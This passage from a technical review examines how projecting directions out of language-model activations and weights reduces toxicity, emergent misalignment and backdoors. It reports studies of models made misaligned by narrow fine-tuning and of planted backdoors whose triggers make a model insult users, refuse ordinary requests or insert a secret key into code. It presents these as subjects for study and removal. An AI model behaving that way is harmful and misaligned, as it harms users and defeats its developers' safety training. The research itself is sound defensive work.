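The researchers set k to 2 for GPT-2 and 10 for larger models. They justify the steps with factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. Their model of a pair is

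x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + Cg + noise,
x⁻ = a⁻μ + Cg + noise.

The columns of B are the toxic directions and those of C are directions for the context. The vectors f and g hold the strengths of these directions in this pair, and μ mainly reflects very common words. Subtracting x⁻ from x⁺ cancels the context, because both sentences share it. Centring then removes μ, which leaves toxicity plus noise:

T = F(B*)ᵀ + G.

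Here B* is B with μ projected out, F holds one row of toxic strengths per pair, and G is the noise. If G were zero, the leading k singular vectors would span the same subspace as B*. By the singular-vector version of the Davis–Kahan theorem, the error caused by noise is at most a constant times ‖G‖/σₖ, where σₖ is the k-th singular value of F(B*)ᵀ.

For one toxic direction and equal noise, Uppaal and colleagues argue that this bound shrinks as either the number of pairs or the width of the model grows. This suggests that the direction is easier to estimate in wider models, whereas a larger width d increased the error in the difference-of-means formula. The results differ because they let the toxic signal grow with the square root of the width, while δ stayed fixed in the formula. Nobody can tell from the algebra alone which assumption is right.

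The experiments measured toxicity by giving models prompts known to provoke toxic text and scoring the continuations with a classifier. They compared ProFS with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. ProFS used 500 preference pairs and DPO used 2,000. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Toxicity before (%) | After DPO (%) | After ProFS (%) | Perplexity before | Perplexity after ProFS |
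|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0 | 36.4 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 36.4 | 30.4 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 33.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 46.5 | 45.3 | 43.5 | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | 45.3 | 43.7 | 37.4 | 13.2 | 14.5 |

ProFS beat DPO on four of the five models using a quarter of the data. On the four larger models, average scores on seven general tests stayed within 0.7 points of the originals. But ProFS did not eliminate toxicity, and the reduction on OPT was small.

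Without centring, GPT-2's toxicity fell to 9.9%, the lowest figure in these tests, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote gibberish. The result in the table came from editing the last ten of GPT-2's 24 layers. Editing the first ten instead raised toxicity from 48.0% to 74.6%, even though the projection was equally exact.

Results from GPT-2 suggest that sampling noise matters little once an edit is based on about 500 pairs. Toxicity was 30.6% after an edit based on 50 pairs, 28.6% with 100, 26.8% with 500 and 26.6% with 1,000. Going from 500 to 1,000 pairs lowered toxicity by only 0.2 points, so sampling noise can't explain most of the toxicity that remained.

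In another test, the researchers swapped the labels of some pairs, so that the toxic sentence counted as the good one. With half of the 500 labels swapped, DPO left GPT-2 more toxic than it had been before training (51.4%), but toxicity after ProFS was 28.2%, hardly worse than with clean labels. Swapping has little effect on ProFS because it changes the sign of a pair's row t in T. The right singular vectors of T are the eigenvectors of TᵀT, which is the sum of ttᵀ over the rows, and the sign change doesn't affect this sum because (−t)(−t)ᵀ = ttᵀ. Only μ changes slightly, because the average now includes some toxic sentences.

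ProFS is robust in this way because it makes almost no use of the information about which sentence in each pair is toxic. Swapping every label would produce nearly the same edit. The drawback is that it finds the directions in which the pairs differ most, whether or not they relate to toxicity. In GPT-2, the two leading singular vectors corresponded to swear words and insults, but the third and fourth corresponded to general topics such as politics. Uppaal and colleagues warn that a poor choice of singular vectors can badly damage a model's abilities.

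### Bias that more data does not remove

Suppose the sycophantic examples are also longer than the others, and length shifts the activations by an amount β along a direction perpendicular to u. The expected difference of means is then δu plus this shift, and the formula becomes

cos²θ ≈ δ² / (δ² + β² + 2σ²d/n).

More examples shrink the last term but don't change β². With δ = 2 and β = 1, the angle in the earlier example is 31° at 20,000 examples per class and never falls below 27°. Splitting the data in half and comparing the two estimates won't reveal the bias, because both halves contain it and their estimates will agree more closely as the data grow.

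Statisticians call such a nuisance variable a confound. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists several that often separate positive from negative prompts, including length, syntax, answer format and the framing of the task. ProFS can't avoid them, since its model assumes that each pair differs only in toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues also applied it to a dataset of general preferences in which GPT-4 answers had replaced the preferred responses. A judge model preferred the edited model's answers to the original's 78.2% of the time. The pairs in that dataset differ in author as well as quality, so part of what the edit removed may have been a writing style.

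In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) planted a confound to measure its effect. They computed a steering vector for each of ten concepts by subtracting the average activation over all concepts from the concept's mean activation. In one version of the data the topics were balanced, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single group of topics. With the skewed data, the vector's cosine with the planted topic direction reached 0.849, and its steering score (on a scale from 0 to 2) fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Projecting such a vector out of a model's weights would remove 0.849², or 72%, of the topic component.

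Because the researchers knew the planted direction g, they could subtract the vector's component along it, which brought the score back to 0.583. Usually nobody knows g, so their own method looks for directions in which activations vary more for the target concept than for the other concepts on average, and keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies in these directions. This reduced the vector's cosine with the topic to 0.071 and gave a score of 0.543, without any topic labels. The method needs examples of other concepts in which the confound also varies, because it would treat a confound that appears only with the target as part of the target.

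A model's own answers can confound the estimated direction. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that accepted every inference they gave it, even the one from "Alice is married to Bob" to "Alice is married to Alice". They built a steering vector from the difference between its successes and its failures. When they applied the vector only to the kinds of question the model had been getting wrong, accuracy rose to 100%. When they applied it to inferences the model had been judging correctly 99.6% of the time, accuracy fell to 40.4%, because the model now rejected valid inferences too. The correct answer to the failed questions had always been "contradiction", so the vector carried a preference for that label and did not improve reasoning. Accuracy still fell to 44.2% when they extracted the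 direction with principal component analysis, a close relative of the SVD step in ProFS, because a better estimator does not help when the examples themselves are confounded.

The same problem appears in research on emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again, and they concluded that the rapid realignment had largely been an artefact of length. They studied fine-tuning rather than the extraction of directions, but a task vector or difference of means computed from the original data would have captured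 length along with safety.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, estimated misalignment directions from 50 pairs of responses in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. They acknowledge that these directions may also encode content or style, and used them only to find attention heads that might contribute to misalignment. They then restored the original model's outputs at the five most promising heads in each version. On nine test prompts, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the version trained on financial advice and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the one trained on medical advice. Restoring random heads in the same layers was much less effective. An imprecise direction can therefore help locate relevant heads, even if it would be a poor choice of direction to delete from the model.

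Another error that more data does not cure arises when the direction itself changes from one input to the next. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports concepts for which different prompts agree on a direction for any one question, but that direction rotates from question to question. If half of the questions use one direction and half use another at right angles to it, the average lies 45° from both, and projecting it out leaves 71% of the length of each. Braun found that steering was less reliable for behaviours whose individual differences pointed in scattered directions. A developer can check this before making an edit by computing the cosine between each pair's difference and the average. (A behaviour that uses several directions at once raises the further problem of directions that the estimate misses altogether.)

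### Different vectors with the same effect

Even with clean and plentiful data, a developer can't confirm that a direction is the right one by showing that it changes the model's behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give an argument from linear algebra. Steering adds αv to an activation at some layer. To first order, the model's output scores change by αJv, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) lists how sensitive each score is to each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then

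J(v + v₀) = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, which gives infinitely many vectors at different angles to v. A vector with this property is non-identifiable, meaning that no observation of the outputs can single it out.

The proof has two gaps. J changes with the prompt, so the two vectors are equivalent everywhere only if v₀ is in J's null space for every prompt. J also has more rows than columns, because a model's vocabulary is larger than the width of its residual stream, so it may have no exact null space at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that J's effective rank is low, but they estimated this from how activations vary over 200 prompts rather than from J itself. Two hundred activations can vary in at most 199 directions, no matter how many directions affect the outputs.

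Their experiments covered five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added random perpendicular vectors to each steering vector and scored the resulting text with classifiers. The scores differed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 that they treated as negligible. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods, a difference of means and principal component analysis. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Braun similarly found that varying the format of the training prompts gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, and that these steered about equally well.

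The equivalence holds for trait scores but not for outputs in general. When Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the scores for the next token directly, adding a perpendicular vector often changed them nearly as much as steering itself had. For formality in Qwen, the steering vector moved the scores a distance of 43.7, and the perpendicular addition moved them a further 40.9. A vector in the null space would have barely moved them. In a test with several kinds of prompt, some differences in trait scores also reached about 0.7 standard deviations, which they attribute to noisy classifiers. Their results therefore support a weaker claim than the theorem's, that quite different vectors can shift a trait by a similar amount while affecting the rest of the text differently.

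Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that steering still works, and they call the limitation "representational, not functional". They object to the inference that if a vector makes a model more truthful, it must be where the model represents truthfulness.

That reply is enough for steering, but not for weight edits. Steering only adds the estimated direction, whereas projection subtracts û(ûᵀh), so the estimate determines both how much is removed and in which direction. Suppose later layers depend only on the first coordinate of an activation. Adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 2) then have the same effect, although the two vectors are 63° apart. Projecting (1, 0) out of the activation (3, 4) reduces the first coordinate to zero, as intended, but projecting out (1, 2) leaves 0.8. If the activation is (3, −4), projecting out (1, 2) raises the first coordinate from 3 to 4, which strengthens the behaviour.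 A developer who has validated a direction only by steering with it still has to test the projection.

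## When the edit finds only part of what carries the behaviour

More examples reduce the noise in an estimated direction, and better-chosen examples reduce its bias. Neither helps if the model can produce the behaviour in several ways and the edit deletes only some of them.

### Two routes to one behaviour

Suppose a model flatters the user whenever its residual stream's component along either of two directions is at least 0.5 (an OR gate), and a typical prompt sets both components to 1. Projecting out the first direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), and projecting out the second turns it into (1, 0). The model still flatters in both cases. A developer who tests one direction at a time would conclude that neither matters, although projecting out both stops the flattery.

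A difference of means can make an incomplete edit look complete. If all the developer's examples use both routes, the estimated direction is (0.71, 0.71), and projecting it out turns (1, 1) into (0, 0). The edit passes every test on such prompts. But a prompt that uses only the first route produces (1, 0), which the edit turns into (0.5, −0.5), so the model flatters again.

The usual way to find the components responsible for a behaviour is to break each one in a working model and look for a change. This misses OR gates. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes earlier work that also runs the test in reverse, by restoring components in a broken model. In the example, restoring either direction after deleting both brings the flattery back, so the reverse test identifies both. The paper's own method starts by deleting a component already known to matter, then looks for others whose deletion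 now has a larger effect than before.

Some routes become active only after an edit, an effect researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts two early examples. In a circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence, a backup attention head took over when researchers disabled the main ones. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of the model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. The compensation can also grow with the size of the edit. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads, one at a time, from Pythia-410M, a small language model. The backup heads contributed more as more heads were removed, and by the tenth removal, another group of heads that normally works against copying had almost stopped doing so.

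*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) argues that redundancy increases with model size, and that a model will remain misaligned unless an alignment method replaces every way the model could implement a harmful capability. That seems too strong as a general rule, because blocking a few directions while the model learns can be enough.

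### A persona subspace in Qwen2.5-14B

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the clearest example. The study looked for a structure that carries emergent misalignment and exists before anyone fine-tunes the model on bad data. Nadaf extracted the subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide.

1. The model answers an ordinary question under a neutral system prompt.
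2. The model reads that answer twice, once after a system prompt that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the writer as carefully cautious.
3. Nadaf averages the stream over the answer's tokens in each reading and subtracts the cautious average from the reckless one. The answer is identical both times, so the difference reflects the description of the writer and not the content of the answer.
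4. Singular value decomposition of the differences from 12 questions gives four main directions.

Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sport and code. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means that two subspaces coincide, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. For the interventions, Nadaf used a separate four-dimensional subspace, which the paper calls the carrier, at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

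Fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice made 27.7% of its answers to a broad set of questions misaligned. In a second version of the run, Nadaf projected the carrier out of the stream at those three layers during every training step, which also removed the carrier's directions from the gradient flowing back through the layers. When Nadaf then switched the projection off and tested the model, none of its 2,100 answers was misaligned, so the fine-tuned weights had not acquired the disposition.

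The projection also eliminated the reckless financial advice that the training data taught. The share of answers to finance questions that gave such advice fell from 90.2% to zero, though Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points on any drop. This measure uses the same alignment score as the main one, so any intervention that makes all answers better aligned also lowers it. We therefore can't tell whether the projection blocked a mechanism for misalignment or the model's capacity to represent a bad character.

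Nadaf also tried the projection on an already misaligned model, and tried filtering the weight updates instead of the activations. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers in each case.

| Intervention | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier projected out of activations during fine-tuning | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Random subspace projected out during fine-tuning | 27.7 | 27.5 |
| Carrier projected out while a misaligned model generates | 27.9 | 17.7 |
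| Random subspace projected out during generation | 27.9 | 28.2 |
| Carrier projected out of the weight gradient | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Weight gradient confined to the carrier | 26.7 | 11.5 |

The random subspaces show that the effect depends on which directions the projection removes. But they are an imperfect control, because the carrier accounts for much more of the stream than a random subspace does, and Nadaf didn't test another heavily used subspace.

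Projecting out the carrier during generation removed only about 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% interval of 17% to 52%. Nadaf suggests that the trained model may also express misalignment through other routes, or that the projection may be less effective during generation. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

The last two rows come from runs that trained only the attention and MLP output matrices. They resemble the OR gate, because fine-tuning could produce some misalignment through weight updates either along the carrier or outside it. Updates with no component along the carrier made the model as misaligned as usual. Updates confined to the carrier still produced 11.5% misalignment, although the model also learned the narrow task less well.

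Adding the carrier's leading direction to the original model made some of its answers misaligned, the opposite of the effect of projecting it out. Nadaf measured the dose as a fraction of the stream's typical length at each layer. At a dose of 0.15, 0.3% of answers were misaligned, and at 0.30, 45.4% were. Adding a random direction at the same doses produced no misaligned answers.

### Three weight edits after training

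If fine-tuning needs the carrier, deleting it from the weights afterwards might repair the model. Nadaf tried three such edits, each using I − UUᵀ to project directions found in activations out of output matrices. Nadaf measured the effect with a margin rather than by sampling answers. The margin is the log-probability of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of a fixed aligned answer to the same question. It is measured in nats, and a fall of one nat makes the misaligned answer about 2.7 times less likely relative to the aligned one.

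In the separability test, Nadaf checked whether an edit can remove a standing tendency to misbehave but leave the ability to portray a villain. Nadaf extracted directions for both from the original model and removed from the tendency direction whatever it shared with villain portrayal, which left about 99% of it. The edit then projected this remainder out of the output matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30. If the two were separable, the margin for misalignment should have fallen more than the margin for villain portrayal. The misalignment margin fell by 0.23 nats and the villain portrayal margin by 0.46, and the interval for the difference included zero. Two directions can therefore be nearly perpendicular without having separate effects on behaviour. This was the least powerful of the three tests, so it may have missed a small selective effect.

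Nadaf tested the subtraction on three published models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Nadaf combined the carrier's directions from the three layers into a twelve-dimensional U and subtracted UUᵀΔW from each output matrix's weight change ΔW. The subtracted component was only 0.3% of the total change. That figure probably refers to squared size, in which case it is close to the 0.23% (12/5120) that twelve random directions would contain on average. Fine-tuning had raised the misalignment margin by about 30 nats, and the subtraction lowered it by 0.03 to 0.15 nats.

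In the third edit, Nadaf projected the same twelve directions out of the six output matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30 of the original model. He then tried to induce misalignment by adding the carrier's leading direction to the residual stream in increasing doses. If the edit had removed the disposition, this reconstitution test should have required a larger dose than in the unedited model, or produced a weaker response.

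The margin first rose by at least four nats at the same dose, 0.15, in both the original and edited models, on a grid with steps of 0.075. The edited model's response was 1.21 times as steep as the original's, with an interval of 1.12 to 1.37. A random direction never reached the four-nat threshold. Nadaf also repeated the extraction on the edited model to check whether the disposition had moved. About 97% of the new carrier lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear, and its cosine with the original carrier was nearly 0.99. The 97% describes the new carrier's direction, not how much of its strength survived.

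The edit changed only six of the 96 attention and MLP output matrices in the 48-layer model. The other 90 could still write along the cleared directions, which helps explain why the carrier was still there.

The dose test instead measures how later layers respond to the direction. Nadaf added the direction to the stream after the edited matrices had written to it, and the edit had not changed that response, so even a complete edit of the output matrices might fail. A failure still matters because anything else that restores the direction, such as later training, could also restore the behaviour. But the edited model had never been misaligned, so the test can't show how often a repaired model would misbehave.

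### Reading directions and writing directions

Nadaf's explanation is that the disposition is "read loudly and written obliquely". A reading direction is a direction in the residual stream that later layers respond to strongly. Changing the weights along a writing direction produces the behaviour. The three edits used good reading directions on the assumption that they were also good writing directions.

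Suppose later layers respond to a direction u, and fine-tuning changes an early layer so that it adds 2 along a perpendicular direction v. A layer in between, unchanged by fine-tuning, multiplies its input along v by 1.5 and adds the result along u. The stream then has a component of 3 along u, and the behaviour appears. Projecting u out of the weight change has no effect, because the change has no component along u.

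To find v, an editor has to trace u back through the intervening layer. In a real model, this means computing the gradient of the stream's component along u with respect to the weights. Nadaf calls this gradient the functional pullback and estimates that it requires one backward pass per prompt, but hasn't computed it.

The example fits the subtraction test well. The carrier existed before fine-tuning, so the original matrices could already write along it, and fine-tuning may only have changed how often they did. But the example doesn't rule out a complete projection, because projecting u out of the intervening layer's output matrix would break the chain, even though fine-tuning didn't change that matrix.

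Fine-tuning barely favoured the carrier's directions in the weights, but it did favour others. Nadaf built an eight-dimensional subspace, the write core, from the weight changes of the three published models. In a new fine-tuning run, 17.1% of the squared size of the adapters' output factors lay in this subspace, about a hundred times the share expected by chance.

Preventing the run from writing to the write core lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for blocking a random subspace. But the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model lost more than half of its margin for portraying a capable villain. Most of the update lay outside the write core even without the constraint, so the core is probably one of several routes to the misaligned behaviour.

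*The Geometry of Learning* (2026), a separate study of 14 comparisons between models before and after alignment training, also finds a difference between the matrices that read from the stream and those that write to it. Changes to the reading matrices were concentrated in a subspace associated with the layer's inputs (average enrichment 2.08), while changes to the writing matrices were only slightly concentrated in the subspace associated with the model's predictions (average enrichment 1.10). These are averages over all of alignment training, so they support the general distinction but can't show where any one behaviour is written.

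Nadaf notes that the result comes from one model, trained with LoRA adapters, and from one way of converting activation directions into weight edits. Nobody has edited the write core after training or measured how much it overlaps with the carrier, so the idea that the two are parts of one structure is an interpretation.

### When blocked misalignment returns

A set of directions can also be incomplete even if every direction in it has passed a causal test. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) looked for features that control emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder on the output of layer 20. They kept features whose activity differed a lot between the original model and a misaligned version, then tested whether steering with each feature could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. From the features that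 passed, they chose the 20 with the strongest effect at an acceptable loss of coherence.

The method then fine-tunes the original model with a penalty on these features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is the square of any increase above its value in the original model. For a feature that falls, it is the square of any decrease. In tests on six kinds of bad training data, with one pass through each dataset and the penalty's coefficient λ set to 13,000, the method reduced misalignment outside the training domain by 93% on average. Unlike Nadaf's projection, it mostly preserved the narrow behaviour, which fell by about 4%.

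The effect depended on blocking enough features at once. Misalignment dropped sharply when Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 13 features instead of 10, but penalising only the three added features did little. This is what we would expect if several features can each support the behaviour, because blocking only a few would leave enough others to sustain it.

Even 20 features were not enough when training went on for longer. After two passes through the financial data with λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

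- The features might have changed their meaning during training. The autoencoder still reconstructed layer 20's activations well, which counts against this but doesn't rule it out.
- Later layers, which the penalty doesn't constrain, might have learned to produce misalignment by themselves. But misalignment also returned when the researchers froze every layer after the twentieth.
- Training might have used directions in layer 20 that the 20 features don't cover. When the researchers replaced layer 20's activations with the original model's as each token was generated, misalignment disappeared. The signal was therefore already present at that layer.

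A new search of the retrained model found other features in layer 20 that could steer misalignment, which supported the last explanation. Penalising these along with the original 20 features kept misalignment lower over several passes, but did not rule out further routes to it.

Nadaf's projection held up better than BLOCK-EM over a second pass of training, with 0.02% of answers misaligned compared with 25.3% in an unprotected run. This may be because it deletes a component at three layers, whereas BLOCK-EM only discourages changes at one, but the two studies also used different models and data. Both methods act during training. After a one-off weight edit, the behaviour doesn't move to another route unless someone trains the model again, although routes that existed before the edit can still produce it.

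### What ten components cover

A low-dimensional subspace seems easier for an edit to cover completely, and some studies report that misalignment occupies one. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on pictures of faces paired with racist stereotypes. Its misalignment score on unrelated questions about images rose from 1.4 to 70.7 out of 100, counting the worst of three answers to each question. Gulati and Raval report that ten principal components hold 60–70% of the "misalignment information".

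That figure is a share of the variance in the fine-tuned model's activations, which vary with the topic, the image and the form of the answer as well as with misalignment. If topic contributed a variance of 99 along one direction and misalignment a variance of 1 along another, the first component would capture 99% of the variance and none of the misalignment. The calculation also doesn't subtract the original model's activations, so it can't isolate what fine-tuning changed. Even if the ten components did capture 60–70% of the misalignment signal, the rest might be enough to produce the behaviour.

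Gulati and Raval steered the model by subtracting the average difference between the fine-tuned and original activations, rather than deleting the ten components. At layer 20, the strongest setting they tried lowered the score from 70.7 to 50.4. At layer 25, the same strength left it at 69.1, although a weaker setting lowered it to 55.3. Further fine-tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated field worked better, lowering the score to 40.8. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that deleting the ten components would remove the misalignment.

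### Backdoors as a favourable case

Weight projection works much better against some backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data, so that the model gives a chosen response whenever a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) introduces NEEDLE, an edit for a defender who knows the trigger but has neither the poisoned data nor a clean copy of the model.

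At each layer, the method takes the difference of means between triggered and ordinary prompts and removes its component along the ordinary average. This gives a unit direction b for the backdoor. In the models that the researchers tested, b overlapped with directions involved in refusing harmful requests, so they also estimated a four-dimensional refusal subspace with orthonormal columns R. They let u = (I − RRᵀ)b, the part of b outside that subspace, and replaced each output matrix W with

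W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/|u|².

The edited matrix writes nothing along b because bᵀu = |u|². For any given input, it writes the same thing in the refusal subspace as before because Rᵀu = 0. But edits to earlier layers change the inputs to later ones, so NEEDLE works through layers 12 to 34 in order and adjusts each MLP's output matrix to correct the drift in the refusal directions.

Kim and colleagues tested three backdoors, each with two kinds of trigger, BadNet and Sleeper. One backdoor made the model insult the user, another made it refuse ordinary requests, and the third made it insert a secret key into code. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that still produced the attacker's response after the edit.

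| Backdoor | Trigger | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadNet | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Insult | Sleeper | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Refusal | BadNet | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Refusal | Sleeper | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| Code injection | BadNet | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Code injection | Sleeper | 0.0 | 0.0 |

NEEDLE reduced the average from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen, while general ability fell by less than 1%. Fine-tuning on clean answers to prompts that contained the trigger, which also requires knowing the trigger, left averages of 29.4% and 29.6%. NEEDLE was weakest on the refusal backdoor, where the unwanted response is a refusal and the edit protects the directions that produce refusals.

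In one case, editing more layers removed what was left of the behaviour. For the insult backdoor with the BadNet trigger on Gemma, editing all 34 layers lowered the success rate from 3% to zero, but it also raised the loss of general ability from 0.2% to 4.1%.

This problem is easier than emergent misalignment, partly because the defender knows the trigger and can run the same prompts with and without it. The difference between the two runs is then almost entirely due to the trigger. Each backdoor also produces one narrow response that fine-tuning added deliberately, while emergent misalignment covers many behaviours and seems to draw on a structure the model already had. The success rates apply only to the known trigger, so they are not evidence about a second, undiscovered one.

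NEEDLE also complicates Nadaf's diagnosis, because it too takes directions from activations and projects them out of output matrices. But NEEDLE edited both output matrices at 23 consecutive layers, with a new direction for each layer, whereas Nadaf's reconstitution test followed an edit at only three layers. Editing too few matrices might therefore explain part of Nadaf's negative result. Projecting the carrier out of every output matrix of a misaligned model would test this, though some misalignment might remain, since even a projection at every layer did not fully stop derailing in *From Behavior to Mechanism*.

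## When the unwanted behaviour shares directions with useful ones

An edit that targets exactly the right directions and covers every route to an unwanted behaviour can still damage useful behaviours if their directions are entangled with the ones it changes.

### What an overlap costs

Suppose the developer knows the unwanted direction u and a useful direction g exactly. Let both have length one, and let c = uᵀg be the cosine of the angle between them. Projecting u out of g leaves g − cu, which reduces the useful direction's squared length from 1 to 1 − c². The developer can protect g instead by projecting out only u − cg, the part of u perpendicular to g. This leaves g unchanged but turns u into cg, so c² of the unwanted direction's squared length remains.

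Deleting u removes 9% of the useful direction's squared length at c = 0.3 and 36% at c = 0.6. Protecting g leaves the same percentages of the unwanted direction's squared length. The two choices are not equal when measured by length: at c = 0.3, deleting u shortens the useful direction by only 5%, whereas protecting g leaves 30% of the unwanted direction's length.

A developer who can tolerate a little of both errors does much better. Deleting the direction that bisects the angle between u and u − cg leaves (1 − √(1 − c²))/2 of the unwanted direction's squared length and removes the same fraction of the useful direction's. At c = 0.6, that fraction is 10%.

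NEEDLE, the backdoor edit, partly avoids the trade-off by measuring the component along one direction and subtracting along another. Applied here, it would remove everything along u and leave the component along g unchanged. But it would turn u itself into a vector with c²/(1 − c²) of its original squared length, or 56% at c = 0.6. It therefore avoids the trade-off completely only if later layers read exactly along u and g and along no other directions.

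Overlap also explains why the task-vector theorem does not allow subtraction for aligned tasks, and it may be why blocking Nadaf's write core made the model worse at portraying a capable villain. How much safety overlaps with general ability in real models has to be measured, and two careful studies seem to have reached opposite conclusions.

### Filtering updates with an alignment subspace

Safe LoRA and CSULoRA are based on the assumption that the main directions in which safety training changes the weights are specific to safety. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on two Llama and three Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

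For each matrix, they used the k main directions of the difference between the aligned and base weights as the columns of U. Alignment training teaches much more than safety, so they also built subspaces from base models that they had fine-tuned only on safe answers.

They then fine-tuned the aligned and safety-tuned models on 20,000 maths problems, on 4,000 harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful examples. Each run produced an update Δ, which they split into a part inside the subspace, UUᵀΔ, and a part outside it, (I − UUᵀ)Δ. They added one part to the starting model and tested the result. As controls, they replaced U with randomly chosen singular vectors of the same difference, or with the main directions of a random matrix.

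The share of the update's squared size inside the subspace grew in proportion to k for both the harmful update and the maths update, as it did for random subspaces. If the subspace were specific to safety, we would expect it to contain a larger share of the harmful update than of the maths update.

The effects on behaviour did depend on the subspace. The table gives results for the aligned Llama-3.2-1B with a quarter of the possible directions kept. "Maths" is the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and "harm" is a judge model's average rating of answers to harmful requests, from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

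| Part of the update kept | Maths, after maths data | Harm, after harmful data | Maths, after mixed data | Harm, after mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2.80 | 13 | 2.80 |
| Inside the alignment subspace | 21 | 3.29 | 20 | 2.90 |
| Inside random singular vectors | 16 | 3.11 | 16 | 2.90 |
| Inside a random subspace | 17 | 3.05 | 16 | 2.90 |
| All | 36 | 4.07 | 37 | 3.60 |

The part of the update inside the alignment subspace produced more of the maths gain and more of the harm than a random part of the same size. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along these directions has a large effect. This is a problem for Safe LoRA, which keeps the part of an update that lies inside such a subspace.

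A developer who wants to clean a contaminated update would do the reverse and delete the part inside the alignment subspace. When the researchers tried this on the mixed data, deleting more directions reduced both utility and harmfulness. Deleting alignment directions reduced utility faster than deleting random ones but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate, so targeting the alignment subspace gave no advantage.

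Useful and harmful updates are less symmetrical than the paper suggests. In Llama-2-7B, with a quarter of the directions kept, the alignment subspace raised the harm score by 0.60 after harmful fine-tuning, while the random subspaces raised it by only 0.17. Maths accuracy differed by only one point, so the alignment subspace did favour harm in that case. But with the mixed data, all three projections scored 1.91, so this difference would not have helped a developer filter a contaminated update.

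Several checks support the main result. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed under the projections, and the models rarely refused harmless requests. The pattern also held when the researchers projected a single layer and when they used DPO for the safety training.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main subspaces of whole updates. The harmful update overlapped most with the maths update, not with the alignment update it partly undoes. *The Geometry of Learning* suggests one reason. The gradient for a matrix combines the matrix's inputs with an error signal from later layers, and the inputs are the same whatever the training objective. The paper reports training copies of Pythia-410M from one checkpoint on ordinary text, on instructions and on preferences. In every case, the share of the change to the attention matrices reading from the stream that fell in the main input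 directions was 3.5 to 6.9 times what chance would give. Shared inputs can explain only part of the overlap, because Ponkshe and colleagues' formula projects the output side of each matrix.

In a last experiment comparing activations, the main subspaces for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the subspace for maths prompts. This is weaker evidence against a safety direction because, as with Gulati and Raval's ten components, the main directions only show where activations vary most. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that single directions can control refusal in a particular model, but they dispute the stronger assumption that such directions form a stable subspace specific to safety.

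### A sparse set of weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for individual weights instead of directions. Their method, B-TAP, gives each weight w the score

I = w · ∂L/∂w,

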